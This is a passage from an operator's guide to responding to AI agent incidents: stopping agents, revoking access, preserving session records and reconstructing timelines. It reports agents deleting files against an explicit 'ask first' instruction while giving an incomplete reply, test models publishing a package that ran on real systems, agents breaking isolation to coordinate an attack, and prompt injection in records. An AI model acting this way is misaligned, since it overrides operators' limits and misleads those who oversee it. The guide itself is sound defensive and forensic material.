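Neas's *Agent Incident Runbook* points out that closing a browser window doesn't cancel its cookies. Someone with a copy of the browser profile may still be logged in, so the operator has to end the sessions at each site.

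Deleting the model provider's key can halt several copies of an agent at once. Without a model, the harness receives no new tool calls, although commands it has already started will continue. Huang describes an OpenClaw feature that can switch to another model, so the operator has to delete the keys for every configured provider.

### Whether to stop the agent or revoke its access first

OpenClaw's checklist starts with stopping the process, while the AI Investigations playbook starts with revoking the agent's credentials at each service. If that doesn't stop the harm, the operator disconnects the network, then suspends the process, and kills it only as a last resort. The playbook's publisher says it is not yet battle-tested.

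AI Investigations gives two main reasons for this order. Killing an agent destroys any data held only in memory, and the agent's own stop controls may fail, as they did for Yue. Losing that data is less serious with OpenClaw than the playbook suggests, because OpenClaw writes its session record to disk. The second reason is stronger, but it doesn't rule out ending the process through the operating system.

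If an agent is deleting files on the operator's own disk, the operator should stop the process before revoking the agent's access. The agent is using the rights of the operator's account on that computer, so revoking its mail and cloud access has no effect on the deletion. An agent working as fast as the developer's Claude Code could delete tens of thousands of files while the operator spends a minute on an authorisation page.

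AI Investigations also tells operators to choose the mildest measure that stops the harm, which here would be suspension. On a Mac or Linux machine, `kill -STOP` freezes a process and keeps its memory intact. But it freezes only the process the operator names, so an operator who freezes the Gateway also has to suspend any deletion command the Gateway has already started.

When a hosted agent is sending mail, revoking its access comes first, because the operator can't kill its process. Removing its access at the mail service takes a few taps from any device and also disables copies of the token. The agent may keep writing messages, but it can't send them through that account once the revocation takes effect.

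The order of revoking access and stopping the agent depends on whether the next harmful action needs a credential that the operator can cancel. If it does, revoking that credential works wherever the agent is running. If the action relies only on the computer's own permissions, the operator has to stop the process.

Yue's agent needed access to her mail account to delete anything, so revoking that access from her phone might have stopped it before she reached the computer.

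Someone else can use an exposed secret even while the agent is off. Neas recommends stopping the agent first after a destructive action, but rotating the secret first after a leak.

### Effects that outlast the agent

An agent can set up automated actions that a service then carries out on its own, so revoking the agent's token may not stop them.

Email is a common place for an agent's actions to continue after its access is withdrawn. A message it scheduled for tomorrow morning can still go out, and a forwarding rule can copy every new email to another address for years. The operator should check scheduled messages, the outbox, filters, forwarding addresses and automatic replies.

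The agent may also have created new credentials. With access to an inbox, it could open an account elsewhere and confirm the email address itself. A new access key may keep working after the operator cancels the key used to create it. The operator can search the mail for welcome and verification messages and look for keys created during the incident. AI Investigations also lists cloud jobs and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another) among the things to search for.

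A public link lets people open a file until someone turns sharing off. Turning it off doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Published code is even harder to withdraw, since other people's computers may install it automatically. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had reached real systems during tests. One model had published a package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Automated scanners got it removed after an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems, according to Willison (2026).

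This happened in a security test, not with a personal agent, but the same limits apply to any published package. Stopping the model a minute after publication would not have withdrawn the package, and removing the package did not undo its effects on machines that had already run it. An operator whose agent has published a package like this has to save a copy as evidence, get the package taken down quickly, and try to find out who installed it.

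### When an accident requires full rotation

A full rotation means replacing every secret on the inventory. It can take hours and disconnect things that were working properly, and it is unnecessary after many accidents. Under OpenClaw's checklist, operators should assume compromise "if secrets leaked". Nothing in the published accounts of Baude's case suggests a leak. New passwords would not have protected his notes either, because the agent had direct access to the folder.

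Three signs do call for rotation:

- **The agent printed a secret**, for example in a chat reply, a log, a screenshot or a memory file. This matters even if the output stayed in the session record, because the harness normally sends tool results to the model provider and the operator may later share the record with others.
- **The agent sent a secret somewhere it didn't belong**, such as in an email, an upload or a web request. Sending a whole folder counts if one of its files contains a key.
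- **An unknown party may have read a secret.** Warning signs include an unfamiliar paired device, an approved sender whom the operator doesn't recognise, a Gateway that was open to the internet without a password, and a plugin from an untrusted source, since plugins run inside the Gateway process.

The extent of the leak determines which secrets to rotate. If one key appeared in a chat, replacing that key is enough, unless someone could have used it to obtain others. If the agent uploaded the whole `~/.openclaw` folder, the operator should replace every secret in it. If prompt injection is possible, it is safer to treat every secret the agent could read as exposed until the records show otherwise.

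It makes sense to start a full rotation with the main mail account, because many other services send password resets there. The operator should use a device that the agent could not reach and keep the new secrets off the agent's machine for now. Neas warns that people often rotate a token but leave the old one in a service's settings file. The service then fails at its next start, and the operator may mistake this for more damage by the agent.

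## Preserving the records

An operator has to save an agent's records soon after stopping it, because some last only a day and a restart, update or cleanup can delete others.

### Four kinds of record

The session record is usually the only one that shows both the exact command the agent ran and the request that came before it.

The runtime log covers the whole harness, whichever session was active. It is separate from the session record, so it may still list a tool call that is missing from that record. Gruber and Hilgert treat such a gap as a possible sign that someone has altered the session file. The log is much less useful for finding out what a tool call did, because under the rules in OpenClaw's *Logging*, as of 18 November 2026, log messages should contain identifiers, sizes and outcomes, but never message text, tool arguments or tool results.

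The configuration and memory state is the settings, permissions, scheduled jobs and memory files as they stood during the incident. It shows what the agent could do and what it had been told before the conversation began. For instance, it may be the only evidence that someone had switched off an approval prompt.

Outside services, such as the mail provider, the cloud storage company and the model provider, keep their own records. These are the best evidence of what took effect, because errors in the agent's files don't affect them. They rarely show why the agent acted, though. A mail service's log may show only that an authorised app moved 300 messages to the trash.

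Reviewing Yue's case would require all four sources, including the session record. The runtime log might show when the harness received her stop messages, her settings would show the queue mode, and her mail service could confirm how many emails the agent trashed.

### What the forensic study found

Gruber and Hilgert's April 2026 study, which they later revised, is the most detailed evidence on what OpenClaw leaves on a disk. They started with a machine that had never run OpenClaw and performed one action at a time, such as installing the agent, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent.

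For each action, a script compared the disk images from before and after and listed every file that was new, missing, renamed or changed, or that had a new timestamp. Gruber and Hilgert filtered out the operating system's background activity and compared the remaining files with what they had typed, so they could tell which file recorded each action.

Almost all the evidence was in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. The main exception was the runtime log, in `/tmp/openclaw`. The researchers sorted the evidence into five classes, which they call planes.

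| Class | What it shows | Main files in version 2026.2.2-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at an action, as far as its provider exposes this | Reasoning blocks and model changes in the session record |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | `openclaw.json` and its backups, `SOUL.md`, `IDENTITY.md`, `auth-profiles.json` |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent had stored | `MEMORY.md`, `USER.md`, the daily notes, a search database |
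| Communication and input/output | Who was in contact with the agent, and through which service | Messages in the session record, `credentials/`, received files in `media/inbound/` |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results in the session record, `cron/jobs.json`, `cron/runs/`, `subagents/runs.json` |

The session record contributes to all five classes, so it is the one to save if there is time for only one.

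OpenClaw keeps earlier versions of its settings file as `openclaw.json.bak`, `openclaw.json.bak.1` and so on, each with the time of its last change. These backups are easy to overlook, but an operator can compare them to find out roughly when the agent gained a permission.

Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the classes fit other software by applying them to other researchers' published findings on Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-specific records in those studies fitted the classes, though Gruber and Hilgert did not examine either system themselves. The classes are still a reasonable checklist for any agent, but the file names apply only to OpenClaw.

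The study covers one early version on one operating system and leaves out main memory, network traffic and paired devices. Gruber and Hilgert also did not test how long the files last, which is what an operator most needs to know after an incident.

### What destroys evidence

In the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied, changing the logging settings can delete old runtime logs, just as a restart can. An operator who turns on more detailed logging to investigate an incident could therefore delete the log of that incident. Other `openclaw` commands may also trigger the deletion, so it is safest to copy the log folder before running any more of them. In November 2026, OpenClaw still deleted dated log files after 24 hours.

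OpenClaw's Gateway keeps ordinary conversations much longer than automated sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, as of 25 October 2026, the Gateway archives eligible conversations after 30 days but keeps their contents in the database. It may delete automated sessions, including those of subagents, once they exceed its limits on age, number or disk space.

Sessions created for individual scheduled jobs have the shortest retention limit, 24 hours by default. If one of these jobs deletes files at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the operator notices on Monday, both its session and the runtime log may be gone. The list of past runs, which is kept for seven days, would still show that the job ran and how it ended. An archived copy of the conversation may also survive, but the operator shouldn't count on it. Setting `cron.sessionRetention` to `false` turns off this session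 pruning, and is worth doing before anything goes wrong.

A deleted session may still be on the disk. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw only renamed the file, adding `.deleted.` and a timestamp, and removed it from the index. By October 2026, OpenClaw instead stored a compressed copy in the database and normally wrote a second one to a file ending in `.zst`. In September 2026, OpenClaw also archived subagents' sessions automatically, after 60 minutes by default, and kept the renamed transcripts. In the version Gruber and Hilgert studied, the separate list of subagent runs could also lose its entries after an hour. An operator should therefore copy files that look deleted along with everything else.

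Compaction sounds more destructive than it is. OpenClaw's session record is append-only, so the original messages stay in it.

Memory files are more fragile because the agent can overwrite them. If the agent read or edited a memory file with its file tools, the session record contains the text involved, and an investigator can often use it to reconstruct the earlier version. But if the operator deletes a suspicious line in a text editor, there is no record of the deleted text. The operator therefore has to copy a bad memory file before cleaning it up.

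Other attempts to help can do similar damage. Neas's examples include restoring data before preserving the broken state and deleting the only transcript that explains what happened. AI Investigations advises against patches, updates or configuration cleanup. With OpenClaw, that includes running `openclaw doctor --fix`, which can convert older session files and move the originals. Chatting with the agent about the incident adds to the session and may cause another compaction.

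### Where the records are

OpenClaw's documentation has been inconsistent about where session records are stored. On 9 September 2026, *Operator incident response*, the checklist covered in earlier sections, told operators to review the `.jsonl` files in the agent's `sessions` folder. A day later, *Session state on disk* placed live session records in an SQLite database, a single file that holds many tables, and described the `.jsonl` files as legacy or archive material. An operator following the checklist might find an empty folder and conclude that the records were gone or, worse, find an old archive and study the wrong conversation.

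The runtime log has also moved. In OpenClaw version 2026.6.9 it was in `/tmp/openclaw`, but by November it was in a `logs` folder inside `.openclaw`. Upgrading doesn't move the old files, so after a recent upgrade the operator should check both places.

| Agent and date | Session record | Runtime log | Automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 (Gruber and Hilgert) | `~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/sessions/*.jsonl` | `/tmp/openclaw/` | Logs after 24 hours |
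| OpenClaw, October to November 2026 | `~/.openclaw/agents/<agentId>/agent/openclaw-agent.sqlite` | `~/.openclaw/logs/` | Logs and scheduled-job sessions after 24 hours, job history after 7 days |
| Hermes Agent, November 2026 | `~/.hermes/state.db` | `~/.hermes/logs/` | Depends on the settings |
| Claude Code, 2025 | `~/.claude/projects/` | Varies by version | Sessions after 30 days without activity, at startup |
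| Codex, 2025 | `~/.codex/sessions/` | Varies by version | Check the current settings |

OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* still listed the database location on 25 October. The Hermes location comes from Nous Research's *Session Storage*, as of 1 November. The Claude Code and Codex entries are the oldest, so an operator should check those against current documentation first.

Hermes keeps more of what the model received than OpenClaw does. Its database has a field for each session's system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window. If the harness sent the model a message that differed from the version in the chat, the database keeps the version the model received. Compaction marks old messages as inactive but leaves them in the database.

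Settings can change all of these paths. `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` moves OpenClaw's folder, and `HERMES_HOME` moves Hermes's folder. Both programs use separate folders for named profiles. On Windows, Hermes keeps its files under `%LOCALAPPDATA%\hermes`.

When the documentation is wrong or missing, the operator can look for files that changed during the incident, an idea borrowed from the forensic study. On a Mac or Linux machine, `find ~ -newermt "2026-11-03 12:00"` lists everything in the home folder that changed after noon on 3 November. The results should include the agent's session record, along with many unrelated files.

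### What to save first

Investigators first collect the data that will disappear soonest, a rule called the order of volatility. RFC 3227, an Internet Engineering Task Force guideline from 2002, lists the processor's registers and cache first, then memory and running processes, temporary files, the disk, remote logs and archives. NIST's guide to forensic techniques, SP 800-86 (2006), also prioritizes data by its likely value and the effort needed to collect it.

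AI Investigations adapts this order for agents and puts all local files on one level, on the assumption that they last until someone cleans up. OpenClaw's log and scheduled-job sessions don't last that long, so they belong higher up:

1. **What is on the screen.** Photograph the open conversation and anything still visible in the terminal.
2. **The process's memory**, if the operator has suspended the process and knows how to save it.
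3. **The runtime log and the sessions of scheduled jobs**, which may have less than a day left. Restarting the computer can delete a log in `/tmp` immediately, because many systems empty that folder or keep it in memory.
4. **The rest of the agent's folder**, including settings, memory files and workspace.
5. **Records at outside services.** Trash folders often empty after about 30 days. Requests to providers can take time, so they should go out on the same day.
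6. **Anything the agent published.** Save the post or package, with its address and the time, before asking anyone to take it down.
7. **What people remember.** The operator and any witnesses should each write down what happened before they discuss it, and if possible before they read the agent's account.

Records held by outside services can become more urgent to save if they will soon expire. If the agent deleted photos from a service that keeps deleted items for only a day, saving the service's list of deletions is more urgent than copying the agent's settings.

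### Suspending or ending the process

OpenClaw's process memory may still hold the context window as the model received it, which is the main reason to suspend the process with `kill -STOP` instead of ending it.

Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory, so it is uncertain how much of the context an investigator could recover this way. The nearest evidence is a 2024 study of AutoGen by Walker and colleagues. According to Gruber and Hilgert, it found fragments of the model's responses in memory, but not consistently from one task to the next. Saving memory takes some skill. On Linux, `gcore` can write a process's memory to a file if the debugging tools are already on the machine. AI Investigations advises anyone who doesn't know how to do this to move on to the next item rather than spend the first hour learning.

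Most OpenClaw operators should abort the run and stop the Gateway normally, because the session record is on the disk and a normal stop is less likely to go wrong than suspending. Suspending is better when the harness keeps its conversations only in memory, as AutoGen did in Walker's study, or when a specialist is available to examine the machine. It is also easy if the agent runs in a virtual machine that can save a snapshot of its memory.

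A suspended agent may carry on with the deletion if someone later resumes its process with `kill -CONT`. After saving the memory, the operator can end the process with `kill -KILL`, but a supervisor may then restart an installed Gateway.

### Copying the records

The copies should go onto another disk, especially if the agent deleted files that have no backup. Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the file system and marks its space as free. The contents remain until something else uses that space, so they could be overwritten by copying two gigabytes of records onto the same disk, downloading software or browsing the web for an hour. Many solid-state drives also erase freed space automatically, sometimes within minutes.

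If the lost files matter more than the agent's records, the operator should use the computer as little as possible and get advice on recovery before copying anything.

In other cases, the operator can work through the following steps.

1. **Start a log of the response** on paper or another device. Each entry gives the time in UTC, who acted, what they did and why. UTC is useful because a chat service, a mail provider and a rented server may each show a different local time.
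2. **Check that the agent is off or suspended**, and that nothing will start it again during the copying.
3. **Copy the runtime log, then the agent's whole folder.** On a Mac or Linux machine, `cp -a` copies a folder and keeps the files' timestamps. Any workspace stored elsewhere needs copying too.
4. **Check for the database's companion files.** These have the same name as the database with `-wal` or `-shm` added.
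5. **List what is in the affected folder or mailbox** before restoring anything, since the list shows what is missing.
6. **Write down the versions** of the agent, the model and the operating system, along with the computer's time zone and any error in its clock. OpenClaw's settings file records the version that last changed it, so there is no need to start the program, although the installed version may be newer.
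7. **Calculate a checksum for every copied file** with `sha256sum` on Linux or `shasum -a 256` on a Mac. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any later change to the file produces a different code.
8. **Make a second copy to read**, and leave the first one alone.

The companion files are essential because SQLite writes new data to the `-wal` file first and moves it into the main database later. If the operator copies only `openclaw-agent.sqlite`, the copy may lack records from the last few minutes before the agent stopped, which are probably the most important ones. SQLite often merges and removes the `-wal` file when a program closes normally, so it is normal for the file to be missing after a clean stop. Copying the files while the Gateway is still writing to them can produce copies that are inconsistent with each other.

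The second copy is necessary because reading a database can change the files around it. Nous Research notes that opening the Hermes database, even in read-only mode, may create companion files or alter one of them.

Checksums can show that a file hasn't changed since the operator calculated them, but not that it was accurate or complete before then. It helps to keep the checksums somewhere other than the disk with the copies, for instance in an email to a trusted friend.

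According to OpenClaw's *Backup*, as of 24 November 2026, the command `openclaw backup create --verify` takes a consistent snapshot of each database while the Gateway is running, so it is useful on a server that has to stay on. The backup is weaker evidence than a direct copy, because OpenClaw cleans up the databases as it copies them and captures them at slightly different moments. Making it also requires running OpenClaw again on the machine under investigation.

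In July 2026, OpenClaw described its backup command as covering the state folder, settings, credentials and workspaces. Some versions keep the runtime log in `/tmp`, outside those locations, so the log needs to be copied separately. Some installations keep their sessions in PostgreSQL, a separate database program. For these, the backup command is the better choice because copying `~/.openclaw` would miss the conversations.

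### Secrets and other people's data

A full copy of an agent's folder is about as sensitive as the accounts the agent could reach. The copy may contain working passwords and keys, private emails and documents, and messages from people who never agreed to talk to an AI agent.

Copies of newer logs and session records may expose more secrets than copies of older ones. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Logging* described a default setting that masked recognised secrets before OpenClaw wrote logs and session records to disk. By November, OpenClaw no longer masked secrets in log files or tool results. If the agent had opened a file of passwords, the session record could contain all of them.

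The operator should keep the copies on an encrypted disk. Huang warns that other users of the same computer may be able to read OpenClaw's folder, and an unencrypted USB stick would not protect the copies either. Uploading the records to a chatbot for analysis would disclose them to another company. If a prompt injection caused the incident, the records also contain the hidden instructions, and a second agent that reads them might follow them.

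Anyone who needs to see the evidence should receive an edited copy, with the original left unchanged. The output of `openclaw logs` is safer to share than the log files themselves because OpenClaw masks the secrets it recognises when it displays them. The masking can miss some, so someone still has to read the excerpt before sending it. Revoking the exposed credentials first reduces the harm if one is missed.

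For organisations that can't store full prompts, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests keeping a redacted version, or a hash (a checksum of the text) with the time, user and model. A hash is a poor substitute after an incident because investigators can't read the original prompt from it, though they can use it to check whether a text they already have matches the prompt.

### Records held by providers

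The model provider may hold the closest surviving copy of the missing context window. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, notes that OpenClaw may send the user's messages, files and emails to an outside model as context. If the provider logged those requests, its logs could show whether an instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" was still in the text the model received.

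The provider may keep these logs for 30 days or less, and for some accounts it has agreed to keep nothing. AI Investigations recommends sending a preservation request on the first day. The request should name the account and the period, and ask the provider to keep the records until the investigation is over. The operator should also record the exact name and version of the model, because providers can change models without announcing it.

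When a model call fails, OpenClaw's runtime log includes the provider's request and response identifiers if they are available. The provider can use them to find the request, which is another reason to save the log early.

A provider may refuse a private customer's request or not reply in time. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom can also demand a copy of their personal data, but companies normally have a month to answer, and the provider may have deleted the logs by then. The demand for a copy should therefore also ask the provider to keep the data until it answers.

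Mail, storage and payment services often let users see part of their own history. The operator should export or photograph the activity log, the list of connected apps and the contents of the trash. If the agent has already stopped, it is worth photographing its entry in the app list before removing its access, because the entry and its permission details may disappear.

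## Reconstructing what the agent did

Once the records are safe, the operator should work out what the agent did before asking why. An operator who suspects a prompt injection will tend to see signs of one in every odd entry, and may stop reading once that explanation seems to fit. The aim is a timeline of actions and effects, with a source for each line and a note wherever the records have a gap. The timeline can include "The agent ran a deletion command at 09:42" but not "The agent forgot its instructions", which is an explanation.

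### The reading procedure

Most of a session record covers ordinary work, so it is quicker to start from an event that is known to have happened than to read the record from the top.

1. **Confirm one effect outside the agent's records**, such as a missing file or a message in somebody else's inbox. Write down when everything was last in order and when someone first noticed the change. The action usually falls between those times.
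2. **Find the tool call behind it.** Search every session from that period, including those of subagents and scheduled jobs.
3. **Pair the call with its result**, using the identifier they share. If a call has no result, the operator may have refused it, or stopped the agent before it finished.
4. **Walk back to the trigger**, which is the message, scheduled job or other event that started the run. From a subagent's session, the search has to continue in the session of the agent that started it.
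5. **Walk forward** from the trigger to the end of the run, and then to anything that later used the same files or accounts. This is how an operator finds damage that nobody has noticed yet.

In the OpenClaw version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, each entry in the session record has a field pointing to its parent entry, which makes the chain of entries easier to follow. The runtime log and the session record use the same identifiers for tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert published a free tool that extracts and links these records, but they wrote it for the file layout of early 2026, and it may not read the databases that newer versions use.

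Sometimes there is no tool call to find because the agent did not cause the problem. Of the 100 failed runs by tool-using agents in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), 12 failed for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. A file on a personal computer may be missing because a relative deleted it, a sync program removed it, or the operator moved it and forgot.

### An invented example

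The record below is invented. An operator in Madrid asks an agent on her Mac to tidy a folder called Archive. At seven that evening she can't find `Lease signed copy.pdf`. The record's times are in UTC, one hour behind her clock.

| Time | Session | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Main | Telegram message from the operator: "Tidy my Archive folder. Ask me before you delete anything." |
| 09:03 | Main | Call to list the folder, with a result naming 1,840 files |
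| 09:05 to 09:38 | Main | Calls moving the files into one folder per year, all with exit code 0 |
| 09:39 | Main | Compaction, with the summary "User wants Archive tidied. Files sorted by year. Next: duplicates." |
| 09:41 | Main | Call starting a subagent with the task "Remove the duplicates in Archive." |
| 09:41 | Subagent | Message labelled "user": "Remove the duplicates in Archive." |
| 09:42 | Subagent | Shell command: `find Archive -type f -name "*copy*" -delete` |
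| 09:42 | Subagent | Result: exit code 0, no output |
| 09:44 | Main | Reply to the operator: "Archive is sorted by year and free of duplicates." |
| 13:00 | Scheduled job | Shell command: `rsync -a --delete Archive/ /Volumes/Backup/Archive/`, with exit code 0 |

The operator has confirmed that the lease is missing. If she searches the records for its name, she finds the file list from 09:03 and the command that moved the lease into the 2019 folder, but no deletion. The deletion command used a pattern that matches every file with "copy" in its name, so it doesn't contain the lease's name, and she could easily conclude that the agent had only misplaced the file. She therefore also has to search for ways of deleting things, such as `rm`, `-delete`, `mv` and whatever command her mail program uses for the trash.

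The exit code of 0 at 09:42 means the command finished without reporting an error. However, `find` also returns 0 when it matches nothing, and here it printed no list of what it removed. From the call and its result, the operator can tell that a command capable of deleting the lease ran to the end, but not that it deleted the lease. To find out, the operator compares the list from 09:03 with the folder's current contents. The folder now holds 1,797 files, so 43 are gone. The lease is among the 41 of those that had "copy" in their names.

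The message labelled "user" in the subagent's session came from the main agent, since the main session contains a call with the same wording from the same minute. According to Gruber and Hilgert, this call is named `sessions_spawn` in OpenClaw, and the session index may list the parent session under `spawnedBy`. Real Telegram messages also began with a header containing the sender's name, numerical ID and the time. If an operator writes only through Telegram, a "user" message without this header probably came from somewhere else.

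The operator's 09:02 instruction to ask first is still in the session record, despite the compaction. No later entry repeats it, including the compaction summary and the task that the main agent gave the subagent. The main agent may still have had the instruction from another source, such as a memory file. The record doesn't contain the full text that either model received, so it doesn't establish whether the main agent read the instruction and disregarded it when it started the subagent.

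The operator saw only the 09:44 reply, which mentions neither a subagent nor a deletion. Someone who relied only on her phone would look for the fault in the wrong session.

Later log entries show that the scheduled job at 13:00 copied Archive to the backup drive with an option that deletes anything no longer in the original, so the lease is gone from the backup too. Someone who had read only the main session would have missed this and told the operator not to worry because she had a backup.

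The two missing files without "copy" in their names were lost for a different reason. Each had the same name as a file in another subfolder. When the agent moved both files into the same year's folder, the second replaced the first, and `mv` returned 0 because it normally overwrites existing files without an error. The names are still in the folder, so the loss shows only in the file count. These files were overwritten before the compaction, so the lost instruction can't explain everything that went wrong that morning.

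### What the operator could see

How much of the session record reaches the operator's phone can depend on the model. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw forwarded only the text marked as final for providers that mark reasoning with tags, such as Google, but did not apply this filter for providers with built-in support for reasoning. An investigator should therefore check the chat on the phone to find out what the operator saw, including whether a warning in the session record ever arrived. If somebody asks why the operator didn't step in sooner, the chat may show that she had nothing to react to.

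Scheduled jobs can be missing from the main session. In the version Gruber and Hilgert tested, a job ran either inside the main session, where the harness inserted an event to start it, or in a session of its own. An operator can compare the job history with the period in question to tell whether there is another session to read.

### Checking against other services

Records kept by other services can mislead the reader too, each in its own way.

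| Service | What to compare | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The sent folder, the trash and, if possible, the recipient's copy | A message in the sent folder may have bounced, and a bulk deletion may finish some minutes after the tool call |
| Version control (software such as Git that records changes to code) | The output of `git reflog` on the computer, and the hosting site's list of uploads | The agent's changes usually carry the operator's name, because Git takes the name from the computer's settings |
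| Bank or card | The transaction list and the payee's confirmation | A pending payment may change or lapse, and its date may differ from the date of the order |
| Cloud storage | Version history, deleted files and sharing settings | If the agent deleted a file in a synced folder, the service may attribute the deletion to the operator's own device |

`git reflog` lists earlier states of the code on that computer, including some that a later command removed from the normal history. It doesn't show whether anything left the machine, so the operator needs the hosting site's records to check that.

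The clocks behind the agent's session record and an online service's log may disagree, so the operator should first find an event that appears in both, such as a sent email. If the session record puts it at 09:10 and the mail service at 10:12, the operator can allow for a one-hour time zone difference and about two minutes of delay or clock error when comparing other entries.

Counts are also worth comparing. If the agent's tool calls list 300 emails but only 287 are in the trash, the other 13 may still be in the inbox because part of the request failed, or the agent may have deleted them permanently.

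### Who started each action

Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four classes: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it began on its own, and those whose origin cannot be determined.

In the invented example, moving the files into yearly folders counts as derived from an ambiguous instruction, because "tidy" could reasonably mean that. The 13:00 backup counts as directly instructed if the operator set up the job, even though no message came just before it. If the agent created the schedule, the operator has to find out what prompted it to do so.

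The agent also derived the deletion from an ambiguous instruction, since removing duplicates is a fair reading of "tidy", but the deletion broke an explicit instruction to ask first. The four classes describe where an action came from but not whether the operator had allowed it, so a timeline should record both.

Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into these classes either. If an agent forwards a contract because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so, the operator didn't ask for it, and the agent didn't come up with it entirely on its own. Recording the source of the instruction is clearer than forcing the action into one of the classes.

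"Indeterminate" is a valid answer. Baude asked his agent to update page numbers, which can't sensibly be read as a request to delete a syllabus, so on his account the agent began the deletion on its own. But the published reports don't include the session record, so an outsider can't check what else was in it. In the invented example, if the main session had expired and only the subagent's had survived, nobody could say for certain who wrote "Remove the duplicates in Archive."

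### How well models find the decisive step

Careful review by hand takes time, so an operator may want a language model to read the logs. For the Who&When benchmark, three experts examined 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*). They spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per run, and were still unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels, depending on the expert.

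The task was to find the decisive error in a failed run. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to follow from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of asking a model which agent and which step were responsible. The first gave the model the whole record at once. The second went through the record step by step until the model found a mistake, and the third repeatedly asked which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the first figure means less than it seems to, because an agent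 may act many times in one run. Naming the agent also doesn't help an operator who has only one.

Results have since improved considerably. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, identified the exact step in 52.7 percent of the same 184 runs. Their method resembles the reading procedure above. A model links each step to the earlier steps whose content it used, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected before choosing one step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked an entry in it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16.

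The table shows how often each method found the right step when Deng and colleagues used the model GLM-5.2. These are the developers' own tests.

| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step | Who&When Pro: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 87.7% |
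| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The higher scores on Who&When Pro, from which Deng and colleagues used 300 text runs, are probably due largely to how it was built. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted an error and kept the cases in which the run then failed. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made by itself. Errors in real incidents aren't inserted this way, so the Who&When figures are likely to be the better guide.

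The column for answers within three steps is the most useful to an operator. A model given the whole record gets that close to the right step about two-thirds of the time, almost as often as DeFA. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this simple method did slightly better than DeFA. An operator can therefore reasonably ask a model where to look and then read that entry and the three on either side, though in a short record those seven steps may be most of the run.

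Both benchmarks also differ from an agent incident. Who&When's runs failed because the agents didn't answer a question correctly, but an agent can answer correctly and still delete a folder along the way. Each run has one marked error, and *CatchBench* (2026) cautions that the run may contain other poor steps. In the invented example, a model might choose the compaction, the request to the subagent or the deletion command as the error, and none of these would reveal the two overwritten files.

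### Using a second model on the record

A prompt injection in the record may mislead a second model as well. Even a model without tools, which can't act on the hidden instructions, might give a false answer, for instance that nothing unusual happened. Some precautions reduce the risk:

- **Search the text first.** An ordinary search for commands, addresses and file names can't follow hidden instructions.
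- **Use a model with no tools**, web access, memory or connected accounts. A model that runs on the operator's own computer also keeps the record private.
- **Work from a copy without secrets.** The operator should remove passwords and keys, and give the model one part of the record at a time.
- **Ask for the identifier of every entry it relies on**, and look each one up in the original. Telling the model to treat the record as evidence and ignore any instructions in it is sensible, but it isn't a reliable defence.
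- **Test it on something known.** If the operator has already found a deletion by hand and the model misses it, its failure to find others means very little.
- **Read the answer as plain text.** Some chat programs load images automatically, and a hidden instruction could make the model put private text into an image's web address. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't open links in the answer or paste it into an agent that has tools.

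A model's report that it found no injection should never settle the matter, since an injection could have produced that report.

### METR's review of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

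The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the models' unedited reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text).

The investigators started with far fewer transcripts, about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the set.

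OpenAI then used a simpler rule to choose transcripts. It provided every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July by the two models involved that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. When METR repeated the test, it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact tool call and about six more to a particular agent. (The categories in its table add up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) Because many transcripts had parts missing, METR concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

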